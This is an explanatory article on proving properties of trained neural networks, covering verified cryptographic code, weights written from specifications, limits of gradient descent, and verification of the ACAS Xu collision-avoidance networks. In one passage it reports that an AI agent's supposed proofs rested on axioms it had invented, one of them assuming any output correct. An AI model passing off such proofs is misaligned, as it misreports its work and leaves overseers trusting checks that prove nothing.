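# Mathematical guarantees for trained models: what can be proved about weights, data and training

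## What a proof about a program needs, and how a trained model differs

A mathematical guarantee for a trained model is a proved statement about a neural network, the data and procedure that produced it, or one of its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure, rather than a person, adjusts until the program does well on examples. People usually judge such a program by testing it, which shows only what happens on the inputs they tried, whereas a proof can cover every input of a stated kind.

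Proofs about ordinary programs are almost as old as programs. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number, as Albarghouthi (2021) describes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Turing split the routine into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole. Many people now encounter this method through cryptographic software. *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, reports that Google's BoringSSL library and the Firefox browser both include formally verified code.

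### Specification, semantics and argument

A proof about a program needs a specification, which states precisely the property to be proved and the inputs it covers. It also needs a semantics for the code, an exact account of what every instruction does, so that the program text determines one mathematical function. Finally, it needs an argument that this function has the property.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of 16,700 lines of code for Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. It illustrates the method with a function that finds the remainder of a whole number x on division by 3329 without dividing. The function multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product to get a quotient, and subtracts 3329 times that quotient from x. The specification's precondition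 is that x is less than 6658, which is twice 3329. If that holds, the postcondition requires the function to finish without an error and return the correct remainder. Semantics matters because the computer stores these numbers in 64 bits, and the program would fail if a result were below zero or too large to fit.

Ho and colleagues leave the arithmetic to an automatic tool, but it can be done by hand in two cases. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² divided by 3329, rounded up. If x is below 3329, the product is less than 2³², the quotient is 0, and the function returns x unchanged. If x is from 3329 to 6657, the product is between 2³² and 2³³, the quotient is 1, and the function returns x − 3329. Both results are correct, every product is far below 2⁶⁴, and the subtraction never goes below zero. The proof is short because it follows the reasoning a person used to choose this constant.

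A whole cipher works the same way on a larger scale. ChaCha20, designed by Daniel J. Bernstein, protects much of the web's traffic. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) describes it publicly. The program fills a table with sixteen 32-bit numbers: four constants, eight numbers from the secret key, one block counter, and three from a "nonce", a value that must never repeat under the same key. An operation called the quarter round mixes four of the sixteen numbers using addition, bitwise exclusive-or and rotation. Four quarter rounds on the table's columns make one round, and four on its diagonals make the next. After 20 rounds, the program adds the starting numbers back in, which gives 64 bytes to combine with the message.

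A proof can follow this layout piece by piece. One lemma establishes that the code for a quarter round matches the description, and another extends this to a pair of rounds. The loop over ten such pairs needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. The natural invariant here is that the sixteen numbers in the program equal those in the description after the same number of passes. Fast versions of the cipher depart from this layout, so proofs about them are less direct. In *The Last Mile*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019) first proved a plain reference version correct and then proved their optimized versions equivalent to it. For the version that uses a processor's vector instructions, they had to rearrange the main loop so that each pass computed eight independent tables. This was intricate, but they knew which numbers in the fast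 code corresponded to which in the plain code.

AI agents can now write proofs about programs quickly and cheaply. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) took a widely used but unverified ChaCha20 implementation, wrote a formal version of the public description, and had an AI agent produce the proof. This took 15 minutes and cost $4.14, and a verifier called Verus accepted the result without any change to the running code. People still need to check carefully what a proof assumes. In an early run on another library, Sun and colleagues found that 11 of the agent's supposed proofs rested on axioms it had made up, one of which amounted to assuming that any bytes were the correct output. Even a proof without invented axioms depends on things that must be trusted. Ho and colleagues list the compiler, the tools that translate code into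 logic, the core of the proof checker, and the faithfulness of the formal specification to the published standard.

### Correct code and secure ciphers

Sun and colleagues proved that the code computes the function in the specification. They state explicitly that this is "not cryptographic security". Given the semantics, one can prove outright that the code computes ChaCha20. That an attacker cannot recover the key from ChaCha20's output is a different kind of claim, because it concerns every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of.

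Cryptographers support security claims in two ways. For many schemes they prove a reduction, which, as Barbosa and colleagues explain, bounds an attacker's chance of success by relating it to a problem that is assumed, but not proved, to be hard, such as the discrete logarithm problem. For a cipher like ChaCha20, the support comes mostly from the failure of known attacks to break the full cipher, which has 20 rounds. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing*, present the best known key-recovery attacks on versions reduced to 7 and 7.5 rounds. These need about 2¹⁴² and 2²⁴² steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Mouha (2021) calls such a surplus of rounds a "security margin" and cautions that no single figure can measure security.

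This kind of support can fail even when the code has no faults. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers working with their unreleased models had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods and existed long before anyone noticed them, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public. A proof that a library correctly computes an affected algorithm would still be valid, but it would give less assurance that the library is secure.

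### How training produces a network

A neural network is a graph of simple operations. A typical node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as ReLU, max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. A person chooses the architecture, which specifies which nodes feed which and what each one does with its inputs, but not the values of the weights.

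Training sets the weights, which here include the constants. They start at random or arbitrary values, and gradient descent repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the error on a collection of examples, each pairing an input with a desired output. Suppose a network has a single node that computes max(0, wx + b), starting with w = 0.5 and b = 0. On an example with input 1 and desired output 3, it returns 0.5, so the squared error is 6.25. The slope of that error is −5 with respect to both w and b, so a step of one tenth against the slope moves w to 1 and b to 0.5. The output becomes 1.5 and the squared error 2.25. With enough steps on this example and a second one with input 0 and desired output 1, the weights approach w = 2 and b = 1. Training a large model works similarly, but with billions of weights. For a language model, the examples are mostly passages of text,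 and the error measures how badly the model predicts what comes next.

Once training stops, a model is a fully known mathematical function. Anyone with the weights file can write down the formula, although it would be very long for a large model, so it is possible to prove things about it. For example, the network max(0, 2x + 1) gives an output between 1 and 3 for every input between 0 and 1, because 2x + 1 increases with x and equals 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. This proof doesn't depend on where the 2 and the 1 came from. In one respect, networks are easier to prove things about than ordinary code. Albarghouthi points out that the size of a network's input determines the number of steps it takes, whereas an ordinary program can contain a loop whose length nobody can tell without running it.

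A trained network lacks an author's plan. Turing's style of proof still applies, with a lemma for every node, but for most nodes the lemma can only bound a number. A verifier may prove that a node's output always lies between −0.3 and 4.1. The author of a cipher could also explain that a value is the state after the sixth round, but nobody can say what this node's output represents or what it would have to be for the final answer to be right. The architecture offers little help, because it is the same before and after training. The proof therefore has to work through large amounts of arithmetic, and the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network.

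Often the specification is missing too. Albarghouthi calls proving functional correctness, as Turing did, unrealistic in deep learning, since people train networks to recognize cats or translate Hindi precisely because they cannot define those tasks mathematically. They can still define parts of what they want. The most studied part is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the answer. For a 784-pixel image c of a handwritten digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a robustness specification might require the same label for every image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of those of c. A computer can prove that some networks meet this precise specification, but a network that labels every image "7" also meets it. The example helps explain why some in the field, including Albarghouthi, hold that writing specifications is harder than verifying them.

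### Soundness, completeness and certificates

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w on input x. The usual verification question is whether f(w, x) has a given property for all x in a given region. The online guide *The Verification Problem* lists three verdicts a verifier may return: verified, falsified (with a counterexample, an input from the region on which the property fails), and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it verifies or falsifies every property.

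Many verification methods are sound but incomplete. One is interval bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each node from the ranges of the nodes that feed it. Suppose two nodes both compute max(0, x) and the network outputs their difference, which is always exactly 0. For x between 0 and 1, the method assigns each node the range from 0 to 1. It does not track that the two values are always equal, so it assigns their difference the range from −1 to 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5 and returns "unknown". A complete verifier would confirm this bound, but its running time on ReLU networks can grow exponentially in the worst case.

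Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a property holds, however long the search, but finding one disproves it, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input.

A certificate is the checkable result of a verification, stated with the inputs, arithmetic and assumptions for which it holds. The arithmetic matters because most proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. A certificate for the exact function may not hold for the rounded one.

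### What a guarantee can be about

The question above fixes the weights and lets the input vary. Other guarantees fix and vary different things, and claims that sound alike in a summary can differ greatly in what they cover.

| Object of the guarantee | Form of the claim |
|---|---|
| One weight vector (one full setting of the weights) | For these weights, every input in a stated region gives an output with the property. |
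| A region of weights | For every weight vector in the region, every input in a stated region gives an output with the property. |
| Every weight vector of an architecture | Whatever the weights, every input in a stated region gives an output with the property. |
| The training data | For every training set that differs from the actual one in at most k examples, the trained model gives the same answer on a stated input. |
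| The training procedure | For every training set the procedure might receive, the weights it returns, which depend partly on chance, follow a distribution with a stated property. |
| A single output | For this input and this output, a stated relation holds, whatever produced the output. |

A claim about a region of weights is stronger than the same claim about one weight vector inside it, and it remains true after any later training that stays within the region. Claims about every weight vector of an architecture are stronger still, but tend to be modest in content. For example, many classifiers end in softmax, which turns the final numbers into positive values that add up to 1. It is therefore a theorem that the outputs of all such networks form a probability distribution. This was already true with the random weights before training, so proving it doesn't show that training achieved anything.

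In claims about procedures, the probability is often over the random draw of the training examples. For example, with 95% probability over that draw, the model's average error on new data stays below some figure. Such a claim can be true even if an unlucky draw produces a model with a higher average error, or if the model gives bad answers on particular inputs.

A guarantee for a single output does not require access to the model's weights. For example, Sun and colleagues did not have to prove anything about the language model that wrote the ChaCha20 proof, because Verus checked the proof itself.

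## Networks written from a specification compared with trained ones

Someone who knows how to do a task can write a network's weights directly, without training, so that its nodes carry out the steps. The network then has a plan, which trained networks lack. Comparing written and trained weights on the same architecture helps separate the difficulties caused by training from those that networks have in general.

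### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Some transformer layers move information between positions in a sequence, and the others transform it at each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match these two kinds of layer. To compute the fraction of letters so far that are "x", a program first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks so far. Tracr turns each step into a layer and gives every variable its own coordinates, so that no two interfere. Lindner and colleagues built it for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what algorithm a network carries out and rarely have a known answer to compare with.

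Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) added loops in *ALTA*. One of their programs decides whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by moving along it and flipping a bit at every 1. The compiled transformer made no errors in their tests. They also trained transformers on sequences of up to 20 digits and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 digits. The trained networks failed on sequences with more 1s than any in training, although suitable weights exist.

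Both compilers need a program in a special language. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that language models can write the weights of small networks directly, which they called weight-space programming. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that such networks are exact. They used 15 networks written by one family of language models, for tasks such as validating card numbers, reading Roman numerals and detecting check in chess. For each network, the model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, and wrote a Python program that sets every weight without data or gradient steps. According to the researchers' own records, 14 of the 15 were right at the first attempt. The weekday network was off by one day for every date because the model got one constant wrong, which the researchers corrected.

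Twelve of the 15 networks were proved exact on every input of a stated domain, and each proof took about a minute of computing or less. A thirteenth, which computes US income tax, was proved accurate to within $1.90. The other two deal with noisy signals, where no network can always be right.

### A checksum with 145 cases

The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, used with the Luhn formula to catch typing errors. The formula doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of the result if it exceeds 9, and sums all 16 values. The number is valid if the total is divisible by 10. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

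The written network has 160 inputs, ten for each position, and exactly one of each ten is 1. The hidden nodes it uses share one row of weights, which computes the total S, and differ only in the constant they add, so each outputs max(0, S − k) for its own k. Three such nodes can detect a single total. For example, max(0, S − 9) − 2·max(0, S − 10) + max(0, S − 11) equals 1 when S is 10 and 0 for every other whole number. Detectors for 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140 together identify the valid numbers.

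Two strings with the same total therefore produce the same output from the first layer. Sixteen digits add up to between 0 and 144, so there are only 145 cases. The proof uses the stored weights rather than assuming this design. A program read the weights, worked through the string digit by digit, and listed the distinct combinations of hidden values and correct remainders that could arise. It found 145 and checked the network's answer for each, all in about a tenth of a second. In a trained network of this shape, the hidden nodes would normally have different rows of arbitrary weights, and the list could grow towards 10¹⁶.

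Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, but the designs of these networks leave few cases to check. For example, the network that finds genes in DNA has a memory with only three reachable states, so checking 192 transitions covers sequences of every length.

### Exactness in rounded arithmetic

These proofs are about the exact functions, and verifiers that ignored rounding have given wrong results. The networks run in a 32-bit floating-point format, which can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 2²⁴ gives the correct 16,777,218. The result depends on the order of addition, which varies between machines and software libraries.

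Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out under a condition that a computer can check. All inputs, weights and constants must be whole numbers, and at each node the absolute values of the terms in the sum must add up to at most 2²⁴ for every input in the domain. Every product and every partial sum, in any order, is then a whole number that the format holds exactly. No rounding occurs, so a proof about the exact network holds for the running one too. The theorem also covers binary fractions such as 3/16, after rescaling.

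For the checksum network, the largest such sums are 289 in the first layer and 44,405 in the second. Trained weights usually fail the condition because they tend to use all 24 binary digits of the format, and the product of two such numbers can have 48. Some written networks also fail it. The one for Roman numerals contains weights such as 0.01, which has no exact binary form, so the proof bounds the accumulated error instead. The network's output is always within 0.0088 of the correct whole number, and any error under 0.5 would still round to that number.

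The theorem assumes full 32-bit operations, but many graphics processors save time by multiplying with fewer digits. Lehmann (2026) studied 60 networks that language models wrote to play games and found that one such shortcut changed the decisions of 11 of them (*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*).

### The limit of the shortest-path network

One of the 12 certified networks finds the distance from a source to every point of a road map or other graph, with edge lengths from 1 to 5. It keeps a closeness score for each point, which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 elsewhere. In each round, the network takes each neighbor's score minus the length of the edge connecting it to the point, and the point's new score is the largest of these values and its old score. A neighbor of the source at distance 5 gets 4,091. At the end, the network outputs 4,096 minus each point's score.

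A computer confirmed that the network's update returns the larger of two numbers for all of the roughly 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur. The rest of the proof is a loop invariant, like the one for ChaCha20's rounds. After t rounds, each score equals 4,096 minus the length of the shortest route with at most t edges, or 0 if that would be negative. This is the reasoning behind the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and it holds for graphs of every size, provided the network runs for enough rounds.

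Scores cannot fall below 0, so the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that on a chain of edges of length 1, the network would be right at a distance of 4,096 and wrong at 4,097, and that with edges of length 5, the first error would come at the 820th edge. They had earlier described the network in their notes as exact at all sizes, because it had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points. Those tests could not have revealed the error, since the edges were no longer than 5 and no distance in such a graph can exceed 995.

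### Gradient descent on the same architectures

For ten of the tasks, the researchers also trained networks from examples. They tried several learning rates and other settings, and in most cases a version four times as wide. They chose the best configuration on held-out training data and ran it three times. The table shows seven of the ten tasks, and the written networks are exact on all seven.

| Task | Domain of the written network's certificate | Training examples | Accuracy of the trained networks |
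|---|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | All 10¹⁶ strings | 10 million numbers | 49–51% (chance: 50%) |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | Numerals from 1 to 999 | 0% from 1,000 up |
| Weekday of a date | 1600 to 2399 | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | 7–15% in other centuries (chance: 14%) |
| Distances in a maze | Mazes of every size, up to 1.39 million steps | 10 × 10 mazes | Below 0.2% of cells in 30 × 30 mazes |
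| Check in chess | Boards with one white king and the kings apart | 20,000 positions | 89% |
| Network routing | All 2³² addresses | 3,000 packets | 98% |
| Sudoku checking | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Fresh random grids | 100% |

A failed training run may only mean that the budget was too small. The researchers had believed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule. In trial runs of 8,000 steps the best setting scored only 60%, but after 30,000 steps every run was perfect on every kind of grid tested, and they withdrew the claim. Routing also reached 100% in earlier runs with ten to a hundred times more data. A claim that learning from examples cannot work therefore needs a theorem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have two such theorems, which bear on the weekday and checksum results.

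### Inputs that the training data never exercise

In a node that computes wx + b, the slope of the error with respect to w is proportional to the input x. If x is 0 in every training example, the slope is always 0 and w never changes. The first theorem extends this to whole networks and most common variants of gradient descent. Weights attached to an input that is 0 throughout training keep their random starting values, or end at those values multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the data.

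The weekday network has a separate input for each century. Training on dates from 1900 to 2099 leaves six of those inputs at 0, so the trained network still uses random initial weights for every date in those six centuries. Training on more dates from the same 200 years cannot change this. When the researchers examined a trained network, the weights for these centuries had not changed at all.

They then replaced the separate inputs with a single number for the century, which is active in training, but accuracy on unseen centuries was still only 0.6 to 2.9%. An argument that holds for every learning method applies here. If two functions agree on the whole training range and differ outside it, they produce the same examples, so a learner returns the same network for both and must be wrong about at least one. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Suppose two tax schedules are identical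 up to $500,000, but one charges 10 percentage points more on income above $600,000. At $1 million they differ by $40,000, so a learner trained only on examples up to $500,000 will be off by at least $20,000 on one of them.

Neither argument covers the Roman numerals. The letter M occurs between 1 and 999, as part of CM (900), so training changes its weights. The 0% score is an empirical result that has not been proved.

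Shaw and colleagues reached a related result for transformers. They remove from a program every rule and condition that makes no difference on the training examples. If any can be removed, the compiled network contains weights that can change freely without altering any training prediction. One of their programs decides whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even by counting them, with separate rules for different counts. Training on strings of at most 20 digits does not determine the rules for larger counts, and the transformers they trained in the ordinary way failed only at those counts.

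Assumptions beyond the data can close the gap. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose architecture already takes minimums over neighbors, and adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. The training set is a few small graphs, chosen so that no network can fit them with fewer nonzero weights than Bellman–Ford needs. The paper proves that any weights whose penalized error is close enough to the minimum carry out Bellman–Ford on graphs of every size, with an error proportional to how far the penalized error is above that minimum. Gradient descent got that close in the paper's experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will, as *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) points out. This later paper proves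 that training succeeds with high probability for several graph algorithms, but it assumes averages over infinitely wide networks.

### Functions that give gradients almost no signal

The checksum fails for a different reason, since its training data cover the whole range of card numbers. Knowing 15 digits of a random string gives no information about whether it is valid, because exactly one of the ten possible values of the remaining digit makes the total divisible by 10. A network that has learned the rule for only some of the digits therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, which leaves gradient descent without the small improvements it depends on.

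The second theorem makes this precise for a family of checksums that differ in which positions they double. If two of them differ in k positions and agree in at least one, the covariance between their answers on random digits is 0.05 × 0.2ᵏ, while the variance of each is 0.09. At k = 8 the covariance is about 0.00000013, so the answers are almost uncorrelated. For a large set of checksums that differ from each other in many positions, the gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever checksum labeled the examples. The gradient's variance across the set shrinks exponentially with the number of digits, unless the network's sensitivity to its weights grows exponentially too.

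The argument follows *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), which made it for parity, or whether a hidden selection of the inputs contains an odd number of 1s. Such results depend on the details of training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from carefully prepared weights. The checksum theorem also concerns the family as a whole, so it doesn't strictly imply failure on the Luhn formula, but the experiments fit it closely. Even with the random digits that the theorem assumes, trained networks ranked valid numbers above invalid ones about half the time, as guessing would.

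### Errors that random tests miss

Because the certificates take little computation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used them to measure how well ordinary testing finds errors. They made 200 copies of each of four written networks and changed one weight in each copy by setting it to zero, raising or lowering it by 1, or reversing its sign. The certificates showed that 567 of the 800 copies were no longer exact. Random tests with 20,000 inputs per copy missed 42 of these, or 7.4%.

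Testing missed 7.4% of the faulty copies overall, but the rate varied widely between networks. It caught all 186 faulty copies of the network for 8-bit arithmetic and all but one of 172 for weekdays. It missed 29 of 158 for routing, where a weight may matter only for a small block of addresses, and 12 of 51 for the checksum. Deliberate faults or hidden triggers could show up on far fewer inputs than these random changes, so the 7.4% figure can't be used to estimate how often testing would miss them.

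### Limits of the comparison

The comparison between writing and training was deliberately unequal, because the language model was given the rule and gradient descent was given only examples. The results therefore show what examples leave undetermined when a rule exists, but not that writing weights could replace training where nobody can state the rule. All the certified tasks have exact specifications, and none of the certified networks is a transformer. A certificate proves only that a network matches its specification, so a network written from an outdated tax schedule could still be certified against that schedule.

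Familiarity with the tasks explains part of the success. To reduce this effect, the researchers took familiar kinds of task, such as check-digit schemes and calendars, and generated 30 new specifications with random tables. They gave each to a fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and proved that 25 of the first submissions were exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were off by at most $0.11 at every whole dollar up to $2 million. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it could think longer and run its code.

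Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a plain program would be simpler for a rule that stands alone, but they see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where a model mixes learned and exact parts. Lehmann also found that plain programs did better. On 20 unpublished games, the strongest language models wrote Python programs that solved 97 to 100% of episodes on held-out levels, whereas the best weights written for a fixed architecture solved 56%. The models did better when they could design their own networks, but 93% of the weights in these networks were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". The clean structure of written networks makes proofs easy, but in the fixed architecture, the first update of a standard training method was enough to destroy most of their success.

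### Trained networks with proofs

Proofs are also possible for some trained networks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to carry out graph algorithms such as finding shortest paths, using an architecture that leaves few cases to check. Each point and edge is always in one of a fixed, finite set of states, and in each step a point receives a message from exactly one neighbor. The point's next state depends only on its current state and that message. The network handles edge lengths separately, through a few fixed operations such as adding two of them, and otherwise uses them only to break ties.

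The number of possible transitions is therefore finite and does not grow with the graph. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked all of them in their trained networks, found that each matched the original algorithm, and concluded that the networks are correct on graphs of any size. The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 points and made no errors in tests on graphs of up to 1,600. Two standard graph networks solved no shortest-path problem entirely correctly on graphs of 160 points or more. Training is not guaranteed to produce a correct network, but the check shows whether it has.

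In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) obtained proofs for binary and decimal arithmetic and for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Their network reads and writes symbols on an unlimited grid. It learned binary addition from 25 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits, and it passed tests with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. They then extracted a finite table of rules from the trained weights, in some versions by taking the most probable transition in each case, and proved that the table matches the original algorithm on inputs of any length. To extend the proof from the table to the network itself, they need assumptions about the network's stability, which they support with experiments.

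In both studies the networks learned from records of an algorithm at work, so the algorithm had to exist already. Papazov and colleagues showed the network only what the algorithm read, wrote and did next, while Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also supplied its intermediate states. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks without those states on the simple task of exploring a graph outward from a starting point, none reached a perfect score. The best networks used their own states to number the layers around the starting point, and they failed at distances greater than those in training.

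## Verifying a trained aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks were trained on an existing table, whereas the networks with proofs in the previous section were trained on records of an existing algorithm. Researchers have used the ACAS Xu networks to develop and compare verifiers since 2017.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

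ACAS Xu uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the "intruder", to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The designers solved an optimization problem in advance and stored a score for every advisory in each of many situations. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

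The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on many aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead proposes shrinking the table by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

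*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a version with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

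Because of this history, the collision-avoidance networks have specifications that most trained networks lack. The inputs are physical quantities, the table records the intended advice, and engineers can say what the advice should be in simple encounters. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for networks because network inputs vary continuously.

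The verification used ten properties. Property 3 requires that the advisory never be "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. It covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Property 5 requires the advisory to be "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

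### What Reluplex proved

Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed which of these every node does, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm called simplex can decide whether any input in the region violates the property. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, postpones these choices. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes and repairs those nodes one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same node five times. After splits on about a tenth of the nodes, the limits it had derived often settled the rest without further splits.

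| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
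| 5: "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8: after "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex checked ten properties, in 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The cases it settled took about ten days of computing. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

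The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the table on that input, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behavior that the specification had wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away.

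Reluplex itself calculated in floating-point arithmetic. It monitored the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as counterexamples are. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

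The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU node can evaluate this clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds the results for all n clauses, and the sum is n exactly when the chosen values solve the puzzle. Finding an input that gives n is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

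One gap remains, because network inputs can be fractions. If every letter is 1/2, every clause evaluates to 1, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The network therefore needs an extra output for each letter x that exposes fractions, such as x − max(0, 2x − 1). Between 0 and 1 this is zero only at the two ends, so a counterexample must also make it zero. (The condition printed in the *Reluplex* paper for this step lets x = 1/2 through, but this one closes the gap.)

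NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual networks are much easier to verify. In the field's 2025 annual competition, one set of tests had 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all of them correctly (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

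### Bounds and branching on a small example

Most leading verifiers now begin with cheap bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. A network with two ReLU nodes is enough to show how this works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

The property to prove is that f is never negative. Interval bound propagation proceeds as follows.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
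2. After ReLU, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.
3. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −1 to 2 for f.

The lower limit of −1 is too low to prove the property. It combines the smallest value of x₁ + x₂, which requires x₁ = 0, with the largest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₁ = 1.

A method called CROWN keeps track of such connections by bounding each node with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing and needs no approximation. For z = x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line gives

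f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −1/2. This is better than −1 but still not a proof.

The verifier now branches on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is positive or zero, the second ReLU passes it on, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If the difference is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0, and f = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative for inputs between 0 and 1, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

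Larger networks need many such splits. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure, known as branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved cases and computes a bound for each. If the bound is good enough, it removes the case from the list. Otherwise, it picks another ReLU node and splits the case into two narrower ones. The property is proved once the list is empty. Bounds usually improve with each split, so Ren and colleagues make several splits at once and then search for the point where the bound becomes good enough. This cut average running time by 17 to 30%.

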